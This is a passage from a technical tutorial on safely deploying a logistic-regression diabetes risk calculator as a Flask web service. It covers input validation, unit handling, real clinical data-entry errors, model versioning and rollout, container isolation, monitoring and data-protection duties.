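    "BloodPressure": ("Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg)", True),
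    "SkinThickness": ("Triceps skin fold (mm)", True),
    "Insulin": ("Insulin two hours after sugar drink (mu U/ml)", True),
    "BMI": ("Body mass index", False),
    "DiabetesPedigreeFunction": ("Pedigree function", False),
    "Age": ("Age (years)", False),
}

def read_form(form):
    row = {}
    for name, (label, may_be_blank) in FIELDS.items():
        text = form[name].strip()
        if text:
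            row[name] = float(text)
        elif may_be_blank:
            row[name] = math.nan
        else:
            raise ValueError(f"Please fill in: {label}")
    return pd.DataFrame([row])
```

`read_form` takes each value by name and returns a named table, which scikit-learn can check. If a box is missing from the page altogether, `form[name]` makes Flask reject the request, so the program never confuses a fault in the page with a blank answer. (`float` also accepts the typed word "nan", which the checks on plausible values must reject.)

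The training script uses the same list and marks the missing values as missing when it reads the file:

```python
import numpy as np
from diabetes_prep import FIELDS

table = table[list(FIELDS)].astype(float)
measured = ["Glucose", "BloodPressure", "SkinThickness", "Insulin", "BMI"]
table[measured] = table[measured].replace(0, np.nan)

pipeline = make_pipeline(
    SimpleImputer(strategy="median"),
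    StandardScaler(),
    LogisticRegression(C=1e6),
)
pipeline.fit(table, answers)
```

The earlier `ColumnTransformer` version would also replace a zero that someone typed by mistake, without a warning. This version applies the conversion only to the old file, so the service can treat a blank and a typed zero differently.

In the web program, `read_form(request.form)` replaces the line that built the list. The page template loops over `FIELDS` to draw the input boxes, so each label stays matched to its column. The program catches the `ValueError` and shows its message to the visitor.

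### Testing from the form to the displayed result

The stored reference cases can test this part of the service as well. Instead of passing them to the pipeline, the test submits them as a browser would and reads the percentage on the page. Flask includes a test client for this purpose:

```python
import pandas as pd
from app import app

cases = pd.read_csv("reference_cases.csv", dtype=str, keep_default_na=False)
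cases = cases[(cases["Glucose"] != "") & (cases["BMI"] != "")]

def test_form_shows_stored_predictions():
    browser = app.test_client()
    for case in cases.to_dict("records"):
        expected = f"{float(case.pop('probability')):.0%}"
        page = browser.post("/risk", data=case).text
        assert f"Estimated risk: {expected}" in page
```

The developer first has to regenerate the stored cases with the new pipeline, because retraining on medians changes the coefficients. Missing values are empty in the file, so the test submits them as blanks. The second line leaves out women with no recorded glucose or body mass index, and a separate test should confirm that the form rejects them. The search includes the words "Estimated risk" because "2%" alone would also match a page showing 72%.

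A refitted scaler would fail this test because every page would show about 30%. Swapped columns or a blank turned into zero would also fail, as long as the test cases include people whose predictions those errors would change.

The test submits values by field name and doesn't check the labels, so it can't detect a box labelled "Glucose" that sends its value as `BloodPressure`. Someone should also open the page in a browser, fill in one of the test cases by following the labels, and compare the result with the stored prediction.

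## Checking the health values people type

Even when every value reaches the right column, the model will calculate a probability for any eight numbers. With the original coefficients, the form shows a risk of 0% if someone types zero in every box, including age, body weight and blood pressure. If the woman in the running example types her age as 500 instead of 50, it shows 100%, and the page displays both results the same way it would display a real patient's.

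A less absurd entry can do more damage, because nobody thinks to question the result. American laboratories report glucose in mg/dL and British ones in mmol/L, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. Suppose a woman has a reading of 120 mg/dL and a predicted risk of 30%, but her laboratory report gives the reading as 6.7 mmol/L, so she types 6.7. The glucose coefficient is 0.03516, so her score falls by

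0.03516 × (120 − 6.7) ≈ 3.98

Her odds (the probability of having diabetes divided by the probability of not having it) fall by a factor of e^3.98, or about 54, from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 0.008. That is a risk of about 0.8%, which the form rounds to 1%.

Similar mistakes happen in real medical records. In 2021 Liam Thorp, a journalist at the Liverpool Echo, was invited early for a Covid vaccine because his doctor's practice had entered his height as 6.2 centimetres instead of 6 feet 2 inches, which gave him a body mass index (BMI) of 28,000. HoldtheFrontPage's *Journalist invited for vaccine because NHS thought he was six centimetres tall* quotes his account and the chair of the local health authority, who acknowledged that "occasional data errors do occur". HuffPost's *People Are Being Offered Jabs Because The NHS Has Got Their Heights* describes a woman invited for a flu vaccine because her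 record gave her height as 57 cm instead of 5 feet 7 inches. The nurse saw the mistake as soon as she opened the record with the patient in front of her. The program has to check values typed into a web form because no nurse is there to notice such errors.

### Seven checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because each one depends on earlier ones. For example, comparing a value with a range means little until the program has identified the unit.

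1. The entry is a number. `float` rejects "33,6", which is how many Europeans write 33.6. Deleting the comma would avoid the error but turn a BMI of 33.6 into 336 and the woman's risk into 100%.
2. The number is finite. Python also accepts the words "nan" and "inf" as numbers.
3. The unit is the one used in training.
4. The value is possible for a living person.
5. The value is plausible. If it is possible but rare, the visitor should confirm it.
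6. The fields agree with each other.
7. The visitor belongs to the population the model was trained on.

A browser can do some of the checking before it sends the form. An input box with `type="number"` accepts only numbers, and its `min` and `max` settings limit the range. These checks are useful because the visitor sees the problem immediately, but they don't protect the server. Anyone can edit the page in their browser, or send a request from a script without opening the page, so the server has to repeat every check.

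### Why "nan" passes a range test

This is the obvious way to test a range:

```python
if value < minimum or value > maximum:
    raise ValueError("out of range")
```

It catches infinity, which is greater than any maximum. It doesn't catch NaN, because Python treats every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN as false. NaN is neither below the minimum nor above the maximum, so the program raises no error. Reversing the test solves the problem:

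```python
if not minimum <= value <= maximum:
    raise ValueError("out of range")
```

The start-up test for the reference cases has the same form for the same reason. Calling `math.isfinite(value)` first is even clearer, as it returns false for both NaN and infinity.

In an example from OpenSSF's coding guide, a program adds up the weights of packages and rejects any that would take the total over 100. Once someone enters "NaN" as a weight, the total becomes NaN and stays that way, so the limit never applies again. The program tries to catch NaN by comparing the weight with the text "NaN", but it has already converted the weight to a number, so the comparison is always false.

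Few visitors would type "nan" on purpose. It is more likely to come from another program, such as a script that submits a spreadsheet of patients and converts each empty cell to text. The result depends on the model:

| Model behind the form | Glucose entered as "nan" | Glucose entered as "inf" |
|---|---|---|
| Scaler and logistic regression | Error | Error |
| The same, after a step that fills gaps with medians | Prediction for a glucose of 117 | Error |
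| Decision tree (since scikit-learn 1.3) or random forest (since 1.4) | Prediction | Error |
| `HistGradientBoostingClassifier` | Prediction | Prediction |
| Coefficients in `diabetes.json` | "nan%" | 100% |

The second row describes the current diabetes pipeline. `read_form` rejects a blank glucose box but accepts "nan", so `SimpleImputer` would still fill in the median.

According to scikit-learn's *Imputation of missing values*, most estimators can't be trained on incomplete data, but some handle NaN without preparation. In those models, a missing value can affect the prediction in unexpected ways. For example, if a column had no missing values when a tree was trained, the tree has no learned rule for them, so scikit-learn follows the branch that more training cases took. A proposal on GitHub would instead choose the branch at random, with probability proportional to the number of training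 cases in each.

`HistGradientBoostingClassifier`, which combines many small trees, can also learn from whether a value is missing. In scikit-learn's *classification model that can handle missing values w/o learning from missing values*, a user describes training data in which 90% of cases lacked one group of measurements. Positive cases were much more common among the other 10%. The new cases all had those measurements, and the model predicted far too many positives.

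### Asking for the unit

It is safest to ask users which unit their glucose reading is in. The form can have a menu beside the glucose box with "mg/dL" and "mmol/L", neither selected in advance, and the server can convert mmol/L readings to mg/dL by multiplying them by 18.016.

A range test then catches nearly all wrong unit choices, because the two scales hardly overlap. If the form accepts 20 to 1,000 mg/dL, a reading of 6.7 with "mg/dL" selected is too low, and 120 with "mmol/L" selected is too high, because it converts to 2,162 mg/dL. The test misses only extreme readings, since a very high one (above 20 mmol/L) would pass as mg/dL and a very low one (between 20 and 55 mg/dL) would pass as mmol/L.

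A small number can be a typing error, so the program should not convert it automatically, even if that might seem more convenient than a menu. If the woman with a reading of 148 leaves off the last digit and types 14, the program would convert it to 252 mg/dL and show her a risk of 99%, compared with 2% without the conversion. Both results are wrong, so the program should prompt her to choose the unit.

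Range tests work less well for insulin. A value of 125 mu U/ml is about 750 in pmol/L, the other common unit. The highest value in the training data is 846 mu U/ml, so 750 entered by mistake would pass a limit based on the data and roughly halve the visitor's predicted odds. Weight has the same problem, since 150 is an ordinary weight in pounds and a possible one in kilograms.

### A schema for the diabetes form

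Pydantic is a Python library that checks data against declared types and limits. FastAPI uses it for its type checks, and it also works with Flask. A schema for the form could look like this:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict, Field

class Entries(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(allow_inf_nan=False)

    Pregnancies: int = Field(ge=0, le=30)
    Glucose: float = Field(ge=20, le=1000)               # mg/dL
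    BloodPressure: float | None = Field(ge=20, le=200)   # mm Hg
    SkinThickness: float | None = Field(ge=2, le=120)    # mm
    Insulin: float | None = Field(gt=0, le=3000)         # mu U/ml
    BMI: float = Field(ge=8, le=150)
    DiabetesPedigreeFunction: float = Field(ge=0, le=5)
    Age: int = Field(ge=0, le=120)

def check_form(form):
    row = {name: form[name].strip() or None for name in Entries.model_fields}
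    return Entries(**row)
```

`ge` means "greater than or equal to", `le` means "less than or equal to" and `gt` means "greater than". Pydantic converts the typed text to numbers before it applies the limits. `check_form` turns a blank into `None`, which only the three fields marked `float | None` accept. If the form has a unit menu, the program converts the glucose reading before this step.

The `allow_inf_nan` line is needed because, as Pydantic's *Standard Library Types* explains, Pydantic accepts NaN and infinity by default. A number field with limits has rejected NaN since version 2.5.0, released in November 2023, according to Pydantic's changelog. But a field without limits still accepts it, and a field with only a minimum accepts infinity. Setting the option once for the whole schema also covers any field a colleague adds later.

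The schema belongs in the `diabetes_prep` package. It can replace `FIELDS` if each field also gets a `title` for its label, so training and serving still share one list. The page template can read the limits from the schema too, which keeps the browser's checks the same as the server's. After the checks, one line builds the table for the pipeline:

```python
table = pd.DataFrame([entries.model_dump()]).astype(float)
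```

If a value fails, Pydantic raises a `ValidationError`. Its default message is meant for programmers, but the error also lists the fields that failed, so the program can put a plain explanation next to each of those boxes. For a glucose of 6.7, the explanation might be "Please enter a reading between 20 and 1,000 mg/dL. If yours is in mmol/L, choose that unit."

### Where the limits come from

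The limits in the schema are illustrative, and a clinician should set the real ones. The training data offer another source:

| Field | Recorded values in the training data | Reject outside | Ask for confirmation outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 12 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 44 to 199 | 20 to 1,000 | 60 to 199 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 24 to 122 | 20 to 200 | 45 to 110 |
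| Body mass index | 18.2 to 67.1 | 8 to 150 | 16 to 55 |

People can have real values outside the range of the training data, where the model has no evidence to draw on. If the form rejects those values, a woman with a BMI of 70 would get no result, although she may have more reason than most to want one. The range can also include mistakes. The minimum diastolic pressure of 24 may be a recording error, because it would be extraordinary in someone well enough to attend a survey examination.

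Limits in clinical software catch some errors but miss others. TPP (2024), which supplies the SystmOne record system to family doctors, sets a maximum height of 3 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg, and accepts a calculated BMI between 0 and 150. The BMI limit would reject Thorp's 28,000. It would also reject the BMI of 186 calculated for the woman recorded as 57 cm tall, who weighed nine and a half stone (about 60 kg). But it would accept the BMI of 77 in the doctor's records of another woman HuffPost spoke to, which was about three times her real figure. TPP points out that a BMI of about 69 is not impossible, so the system must be able to record one.

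Tighter limits exclude real people. Cegedim Healthcare Solutions' *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2024) describes a BMI calculator that rejects any weight over 200 kg and any height over 2 metres. A man who is 2.03 metres tall can't use it, and neither can someone who weighs 210 kg, even though the tool is meant to measure obesity.

The company's main record system, Vision 3, uses two sets of limits instead. It rejects any weight above 1,000 kg. For any other weight outside 0.5 to 180 kg, it prompts the user to check the value but lets them continue. A health form should do the same, because one pair of limits can't both accept the real measurements of very ill people and catch typing errors.

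The limits for asking can't be too tight either. TPP and the doctors' professional body, the Royal College of General Practitioners (2024), both warn of "alert fatigue", in which users see so many warnings that they stop reading them. Suppose each of the eight fields questions the most unusual 5% of genuine values. If the fields are independent, the share of visitors who see at least one question is

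1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

or about a third. If each field questions only 0.2% of genuine values, the share falls to 1.6%.

### Plausible values that don't fit together

Some errors pass every check that looks at one field at a time. In February 2004 a clinician recorded an 11-year-old boy, Alexander Reid, as 145 cm tall and weighing 145 kg. That gives a BMI of 68.97, while his recorded BMI at nine had been 14.88. In 2021, aged 28, he received an early invitation for a Covid vaccine, and he died of a rare clotting reaction after his second dose.

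In the coroner's *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Longstaff (2024) concluded that Reid was classed as vulnerable because of the wrong BMI. If he had not been invited early, later advice that people under 30 should not start with that vaccine would have covered him. Longstaff wrote that Reid would not have died when he did if the clinician had not recorded the BMI or the computer had flagged it.

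NHS England (2024), which runs the health service in England, thinks the 2004 entry is unlikely to have caused the invitation, because its national risk assessment ignored any BMI more than five years old. It couldn't comment on the separate lists that local areas drew up. The cause of the invitation is therefore uncertain, but nobody disputes that the entry was wrong.

A weight of 145 kg is below the 180 kg at which Vision 3 asks for a check, and a BMI of 68.97 is within TPP's limits. The Royal College of General Practitioners listed other signs that a computer could have detected:

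- A height of 145 cm is typical for a boy of that age, but only about 4 boys in 1,000 would weigh more than 65 kg.
- The same number appears in both boxes, which suggests that someone typed the height twice.
- His weight and BMI had risen far faster than a child normally grows.

The organisations disagreed about how easy such checks would be to introduce. The Royal College called the signs "readily computable". NHS England wrote that there was currently no workable way to validate values the system calculates from other fields, such as BMI, and that the normal range varies with age, sex and possibly ethnicity. EMIS (2024), another supplier, decided that its current software needed no changes, because it already shows earlier values and a graph next to the new entry and changes colour if a height is outside the expected limits. These displays help if the user looks at them, but they don't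 require a response. The Royal College's expert committee said it could not estimate how much improving data entry would help, because nobody had analysed all the causes of the error.

A small web form is much easier to change than a national record system. Many people remember their blood pressure as two numbers, such as "118 over 72", but the diabetes form asks only for the second. If the woman in the running example types 118 by mistake, her predicted risk falls from 72% to 58%. A limit based on the training data would not catch the mistake, because 118 is within their range. The form can ask for both numbers and compare them. It can also ask for height and weight and calculate the BMI, so visitors don't need to know it.

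```python
def disagreements(entries, systolic, height_cm, weight_kg):
    found = []
    diastolic = entries.BloodPressure
    if systolic and diastolic and systolic <= diastolic:
        found.append("Is the first blood pressure number the larger one?")
    if height_cm == weight_kg:
        found.append("Are your height and weight really the same number?")
    if entries.Pregnancies > entries.Age - 12:
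        found.append("Are your age and number of pregnancies both right?")
    return found
```

The web app uses the extra values only for checks and calculations, so the model still receives eight columns. Each message is a question because a few people do weigh 150 kg and are 150 cm tall.

### Rejecting, asking or clipping

A third way to deal with an unusual value is clipping, which replaces it with the nearest permitted one. NHS England's risk assessment changed any BMI below 15 to 15 and any above 47 to 47, and marked the value as corrected in its processing file. The reasoning was that 99.9% of BMIs in the UK are between 15 and 47, so a figure outside that range was probably a mistake. If a patient had no recent BMI, the assessment used 31.

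Clipping is a problem because it turns an impossible value into an extreme but believable one. Thorp's BMI of 28,000 would become 47, which is still above 40, the threshold for morbid obesity. The table compares the three responses for two visitors, using the training range as the limits.

| Response | Types 6.7 for a glucose of 120 | Correctly types a BMI of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Corrects the entry and sees 30% | Gets no result |
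| Ask for confirmation | Corrects it, or clicks past the question and sees 1% | Confirms it and gets a result |
| Clip silently | Sees 3% | Gets a slightly low result, based on a BMI of 67.1 |

Clipping was a reasonable choice for NHS England, which was processing a whole country's records in a hurry and couldn't ask each patient. It also marked the corrected values, which let staff find them later. Visitors filling in a web form can check their own entries, so there is little excuse for guessing. The form should reject impossible values, prompt visitors to confirm improbable ones and never change a number without notifying them.

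Each confirmation has to apply to only one value. If the visitor confirms a BMI of 70 and then changes it to 90, the form should ask again. A question that repeats the number and its unit, such as "You entered a glucose of 30 mg/dL. Is that right?", is better than a general warning because the visitor can compare the value with the laboratory report.

### People the model was not trained on

Someone can enter correct values and still belong to a group missing from the training data, which contain only women aged 21 to 81. Sex isn't one of the eight inputs, so a man would type zero for pregnancies and get a prediction based on women who have never been pregnant. The form has to ask about sex separately, even though the model doesn't use the answer.

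People who already have diabetes don't need a prediction either. No woman in the training data has a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL or more, because that result would have counted as diabetes under the study's definition. The model would still give the woman in the running example a 94% risk if her reading were 200. If a visitor confirms a reading of 200 or more, the form should advise her to see a doctor instead of showing a percentage.

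Established risk calculators have similar rules. QRISK2, which British doctors have used to estimate the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, is not meant for people over 85. *In full*, a 2016 letter from Geddes to doctors' practices, includes advice not to use it for anyone who already has cardiovascular disease, type 1 diabetes, moderate to severe kidney disease or an inherited form of high cholesterol. Doctors should treat all these people as high-risk without calculating a score. Rejecting their entries with only an error message would be a poor response, because they may need care more urgently than people who get a score.

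Pima heritage is the hardest condition to handle. Requiring it would exclude almost everyone who might find the form online, but without it the form would show people a risk that is probably too high, for the same reason as with women in Rochester. Input checks can't solve this, so the developer needs a model tested on the people who will use it.

### Wrong values that pass every check

The researchers who collected the Pima data measured the women's height and weight, but visitors to a public form report their own. People tend to overstate their height and understate their weight. If the woman in the running example is 165 cm tall and weighs 91.5 kg, her BMI is 33.6. If she types 167 cm and 89 kg, it becomes 31.9 and her predicted risk falls from 72% to 69%. The error is small and no limit could detect it, but when most people err in the same direction, the form will underestimate risk on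 average.

Blood pressure varies from hour to hour, and a visitor may remember a reading from months ago or round it to the nearest ten. An error of 10 mm Hg would put the woman's predicted risk between 69% and 75%. This is less serious than a typing error in the glucose box, because blood pressure has little weight in the model.

The most harmful mistake of this kind is probably entering a result from the wrong glucose test. The model expects a reading taken two hours after a sugar drink, but many people know only their fasting level, which is usually lower. If the woman types her fasting level of 95 instead of 148, her predicted risk falls from 72% to 29%. The 95 is a correct and plausible reading in the right unit, so the form should ask which test it came from and give no result for a fasting one.

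### The QRISK2 fault in SystmOne

Some clinics fill in the form automatically from a patient's record to avoid typing errors, but this can cause other errors, as happened with the version of QRISK2 built into TPP's SystmOne.

Medical records store diagnoses as codes, and SystmOne used a different coding system from QRISK2. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes had been left out of the tool before it was built in, and that there were further errors in translating codes between the two systems. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected across about 2,600 practices, with some cases going back to 2009.

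TPP identified the fault in April 2016 and asked doctors to stop using the calculator. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed by 9 June that TPP had fixed it. The fault had made some scores too high and others too low, but the MHRA considered the overall risk to patients low.

The fault arose only when SystmOne took the data from the medical record. According to Geddes's letter, it did not affect the score if a doctor cleared the calculator and entered the details by hand. Range checks would not have helped, because a record with a missing diagnosis looks the same as a healthy patient's record.

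Tests suggested that the average difference between the old and new scores was fairly small, but small differences matter near a treatment threshold. Doctors in England were advised to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to people whose ten-year risk was above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough. A patient whose score should have been 11% but came out as 9% might not have been offered statins.

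A clinic that plans to fill in the diabetes form from its records can test for this fault before release. Staff choose a few dozen patients, including some with each relevant condition, and enter their details by hand from the original notes. They then have the program fill in the form for the same patients and compare all eight values as well as the predicted risks, because errors in two inputs can cancel out in the predicted risk.

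## Releasing, isolating and monitoring the service

All the checks so far cover the service only as it was when they were run. The developer will later retrain the model, install security fixes and change the form, and any of these changes can alter the results people see.

### Fixed version numbers

If every new model overwrites `diabetes.pkl`, nobody can find out later which model produced a particular result. The training script should give each model a new number and save it as `diabetes-7.pkl`, then `diabetes-8.pkl`, and so on. Many storage services have a setting that stops everyone, including the uploader, from overwriting a file. The web program's code then names one version and its hash:

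```python
MODEL_VERSION = 7
EXPECTED = "..."    # SHA-256 of diabetes-7.pkl

data = Path(f"models/diabetes-{MODEL_VERSION}.pkl").read_bytes()
```

The service stores the model's version number with every prediction it keeps. If the developer discovers that version 7 contains the wrong medians, the clinic can look up everyone who received a result from it and recalculate. The service should also record the web program's Git revision with each prediction, because a fault in the unit conversion gives wrong results even with a good model.

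Registries often let a team attach a movable label, such as "production", to a version. The service should still record the number.

Uploading a model and putting it into use should require different accounts:

| Account | Upload a new version | Choose the version in use | Read model files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Yes | No | No |
| Release manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| Web service | No | No | Yes |

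An attacker who steals the training job's password can upload a malicious model as version 8, but the service keeps loading version 7 until the release manager switches it. This protects the service only if the release manager checks the new file first. Separate accounts for uploading and releasing models help even a developer working alone, because an automatic training job has to keep its password on a machine where an attacker might find it.

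### A hidden trial of the new version

Tests on stored data can't show how a new model will behave with today's visitors. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) draws on Google's experience to recommend running the old and new models at the same time and gradually moving visitors to the new one. On a health form, the new model should first run without anyone seeing its results.

In this hidden trial, the web program sends each valid form entry to both versions of the model but shows the visitor only the old version's result. The new version, version 8, runs in its own container because it may need a different release of scikit-learn. The web program calls it in the background so that a slow or broken version 8 doesn't delay the page.

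Suppose the page advises a blood test when the predicted risk is 30% or more. After 1,000 users, the comparison looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Effect of moving from version 7 to version 8 | Users |
|---|---|
| Same advice | 970 |
| No longer advised to have a blood test | 21 |
| Newly advised to have a blood test | 9 |

The advice changes for 30 of the 1,000 people, or 3%. Version 7 advised 400 of them to have a test and version 8 advises 388, so a chart of the totals would show a difference of only 12. If these users are typical, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%, which is 400 to 800 people a year for a service with 20,000 annual users.

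The developer next looks at how far each person's risk moved. For 26 of the 30 it moved by less than two percentage points, for example from 30.6% to 29.4%. Someone so close to the threshold could have landed on either side of it. The other four fell by more than 10 points, and all four are over 65. That pattern needs an explanation, because a model can improve overall while getting much worse for one group. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy rises by 1% worldwide but drops by 50% in one country.

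None of this reveals which version is right, since nobody yet knows which of the 1,000 users have diabetes. For the 768 women in the public table the answers are known. The developer can use cross-validation to get predictions from both versions for women they were not trained on. Suppose 23 of these women change category:

| | Have diabetes | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer advised to have a test | 3 | 11 | 14 |
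| Newly advised to have a test | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Version 8 would find two more women with diabetes and send seven fewer healthy women for a test. That is mildly encouraging, but a five-to-three split could easily be chance.

A clinician who is responsible for the advice should decide whether to release version 8, because the decision involves weighing missed cases against unnecessary tests. A service without such a clinician shouldn't give this advice. The developer prepares the comparison and can block a release for technical reasons, but shouldn't approve their own model. The clinician and developer should write down the limits before the trial starts, because people who have spent weeks on a new model will be tempted to accept whatever it does. In this example, the clinician should hold the release until someone explains the four large drops.

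### Moving visitors across, and going back

After the hidden trial, the service can show version 8's results to a small share of visitors. It should assign each visitor to one version and keep them there, or a woman who submits the form twice might get two different answers:

```python
import hashlib

def version_for(visitor_id):     # random text from a cookie
    digest = hashlib.sha256(visitor_id.encode()).hexdigest()
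    return 8 if int(digest, 16) % 100 < 5 else 7
```

This sends about 5% of visitors to version 8. On a small service, this stage reveals little because version 8 receives so few forms. If it crashes on one form in 100, it takes about 300 forms to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If the service receives 200 forms a day, version 8 gets about ten of them, so reaching 300 would take a month. The hidden trial processes every form, so it reaches 300 in a day and a half. The shared stage is still useful for a few days to catch faults in the page itself.

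The effort a gradual release takes also depends on the tools. Many of the Google teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed released models gradually, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had tried a gradual release once and found it so painful that they never wanted to do another.

To roll back from version 8, the developer restores version 7's number and hash and restarts the service. This works only if the old file and container image still exist and the form still works with the old model. If version 8 added a question about smoking, the program has to leave out the answer when it uses version 7. Breck and colleagues advise practising rollbacks when nothing is wrong, so that developers discover any missing file before an emergency.

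Rolling back doesn't correct the results people have already seen. A clinic can use the stored version numbers to work out which patients to contact, but the operator of an anonymous form can only put a notice on the page.

### Limiting what a hostile file can do

The checks before loading can fail, so the operator should also restrict the process that loads the model.

| Measure | What it stops if a hostile file loads | What it does not stop |
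|---|---|---|
| Load the file once, at start-up | Further runs of the file's loading code until the next restart | The first run |
| Account without administrator rights | Changes to the operating system; reading other accounts' protected files | Reading whatever the service can read |
| Read-only file system | Edits to `app.py`; installing a program that survives a restart | Code that stays in memory; changes to a database |
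| No outgoing network | Downloading tools, opening a remote command line, sending data out | False predictions |
| No unneeded credentials | Using the service's keys to enter storage or other systems | Misuse of any password the service does need |
| Memory and time limits | Exhausting the whole machine | Crashing this one service |

Blocking outgoing connections is especially effective against the attacks seen so far, because the malicious files that ReversingLabs and Rapid7 found on Hugging Face had to connect to another computer to be useful to an attacker.

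With Docker, two commands set most of these limits:

```text
docker network create --internal model-net

docker run --network model-net --user 1000:1000 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 1g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
  diabetes-service@sha256:...
```

The first command creates a private network with no route to the internet. Visitors' requests arrive through a proxy, a small program connected to both this network and the public one. `--user` runs the service under an ordinary account, and `--tmpfs` gives gunicorn the small temporary folder it needs. The next line removes special system privileges and prevents the program from regaining them. The limits on memory, processor time and number of processes also provide much of the sandbox that scikit-learn recommends for ONNX models.

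Gunicorn's `--preload` option loads the program, including the model, once before starting the workers. By default, gunicorn replaces a worker that has been silent for 30 seconds. That limit doesn't cover preloading, so whatever starts the container should stop it if the service isn't ready within about a minute.

Running the model in its own container is a larger improvement. The web program keeps the visitors' names and the database password, sends eight numbers to the model's container and receives a probability. Code in a malicious model file then has no access to the names or the password.

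Malicious code inside a container could still collect the eight numbers entered in the form and return false results. If an attacker entered a secret combination of values, the code could also return someone's stored reading disguised as a risk percentage. A page that shows whole percentages can display 101 different values, so two replies are enough to reveal one glucose reading. This is far slower than copying a database, but network rules won't prevent it. Containers also share the host machine's kernel, and a flaw there can let code escape.

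If a hostile file has run, rolling back to the previous model isn't enough. The operator has to rebuild the machine from a clean image and change every password the process could read.

### Ordinary web faults

The tutorial's `debug=True` has no effect under gunicorn, which skips the `if __name__ == "__main__"` block that contains it. The danger is that someone who logs in to the server to fix a problem might type `python app.py`, which runs the block and turns on debug mode. Deleting the block from the released program prevents this.

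Several other common mistakes matter more than usual on a health form:

- Without HTTPS, anyone on the same network can read the values on their way to the server.
- If the service stores results at addresses such as `/result/1042`, a visitor can change the number and see someone else's. The program has to check who is asking.
- Flask's HTML templates neutralise any code in the text they display. A program that builds its own page from typed text may let that text run as a script in the browser.
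- A script can send thousands of requests, or one enormous one. The proxy should limit the rate, and Flask's `MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH` setting limits the size.

### The ML Test Score as a checklist

A service can keep running while its results get worse, so someone has to monitor it. Breck and colleagues list 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for doing a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A diabetes service with 4 points for data, 3 for model development, 5.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring would score 1, which in the rubric means there may be "serious holes in reliability".

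No test was used by more than 80% of the 36 Google teams interviewed. The check for differences between training and serving inputs was among the least common, although such differences had caused problems for many teams. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that prepared its model's inputs had no tests.

The scoring bands reflect Google's own systems in 2017, most of which retrained continuously and served heavy traffic. Some tests make little sense for a small form, such as being able to add new input columns quickly. The seven monitoring tests have aged well:

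| Monitoring test | For the diabetes service |
|---|---|
| The team hears about changes in its data sources | The laboratory gives notice before changing a unit or a test |
| Inputs fit the schema | Count rejected entries and compare values with earlier months |
| Training and serving prepare inputs identically | Run the test from form to displayed result after every change |
| The model is not too old | Record the training date and set a date for review |
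| The numbers are stable | Raise an alarm if training or prediction produces NaN or infinity |
| Speed and memory use have not worsened | Track both for each model version |
| Predictions are still accurate | Compare them with later blood tests |

Today free libraries such as Evidently can produce many of the comparisons automatically. The harder part is deciding which differences deserve an alarm.

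### What to watch

Rejected entries are the easiest signal to monitor, because the service can count them without storing any of the values entered. Suppose about eight of 200 daily submissions (4%) normally fail a check. An alarm set at 17 or more rejections a day would go off by chance about once a year. If it goes off the day after a redesign and most of the rejections are for glucose, the unit menu has probably stopped working.

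Monitoring should compare the distribution of this month's inputs with both the training data and last month's inputs. If visitors differ from the training data, the model may not suit them, and on a public form this difference will exist from the first day. A change since last month suggests that different people are using the form or that they are filling it in differently. For example, if the median glucose falls from 112 to 94 in a week, a new link may be bringing in younger visitors, or people may have started to enter fasting readings.

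The developer should monitor the average predicted risk, the share of predictions above the threshold and the most common displayed percentage. The last of these would immediately reveal a scaler that is refitted to each visitor's data, because that error gives everyone the same result.

Patients' actual outcomes are the best evidence of how well the model works, but they are also the hardest to get. The operator of a public form never finds out which users turned out to have diabetes, but a clinic can compare predictions with later test results. If 50 patients had an average predicted risk of 40%, about 20 should have diabetes. If only nine do, the gap is more than three standard deviations, and the model is overstating the risk. This would not be surprising in a clinic with few Pima patients.

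This comparison leaves out most low-risk patients, because those with a predicted risk of 5% rarely have the blood test. The clinic therefore finds few of the cases that the model missed. Offering the test to a random sample of low-risk patients would let the clinic estimate how many there are. The hospital team that predicted genetic test results in 2025 had the same problem in principle, because its live score covered only patients whose doctors had ordered the test.

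### Keeping health values out of addresses and logs

The diabetes form uses POST, which sends the values in the body of the request. With GET, the other common method, the browser would put them in the address, as in `/risk?Glucose=148&Age=50`. Addresses end up in browser histories, server logs and visitor statistics.

Error messages are a less obvious way for health data to leak. When Python can't convert "33,6" to a number, its error message includes that text. Pydantic's messages also include the rejected value unless the developer sets `hide_input_in_errors=True` in the schema's configuration. Error-reporting services may copy the whole request or the program's variables, so the developer has to switch that off too.

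Every record needs a deletion date, and the deletion has to reach the backups too. These periods are only illustrations:

| Record | Contents | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Time, page, visitor's internet address | 14 days |
| Error log | Type of error and name of the field, no values | 30 days |
| Hidden trial | The eight values and both predictions | Until the release decision |
| Monitoring | Daily counts in broad ranges | 2 years |
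| Clinic results | Values, prediction, model and code versions | As long as the medical record |

Even counts can identify someone. If only one visitor in a small town was over 80 with a body mass index above 60, the neighbours may know who it was. Merging ranges until each contains at least ten people reduces the risk.

### Duties under GDPR and US law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection, and the UK has its own version with similar duties. It can apply to an operator outside the EU who offers the form to people there. Not saving anything doesn't avoid it, because calculating a risk from someone's data already counts as processing. The main duties for a risk form are:

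- have a legal basis, and meet one of the additional conditions for health data. A public form will usually need explicit consent, while a clinic may be able to rely on providing care;
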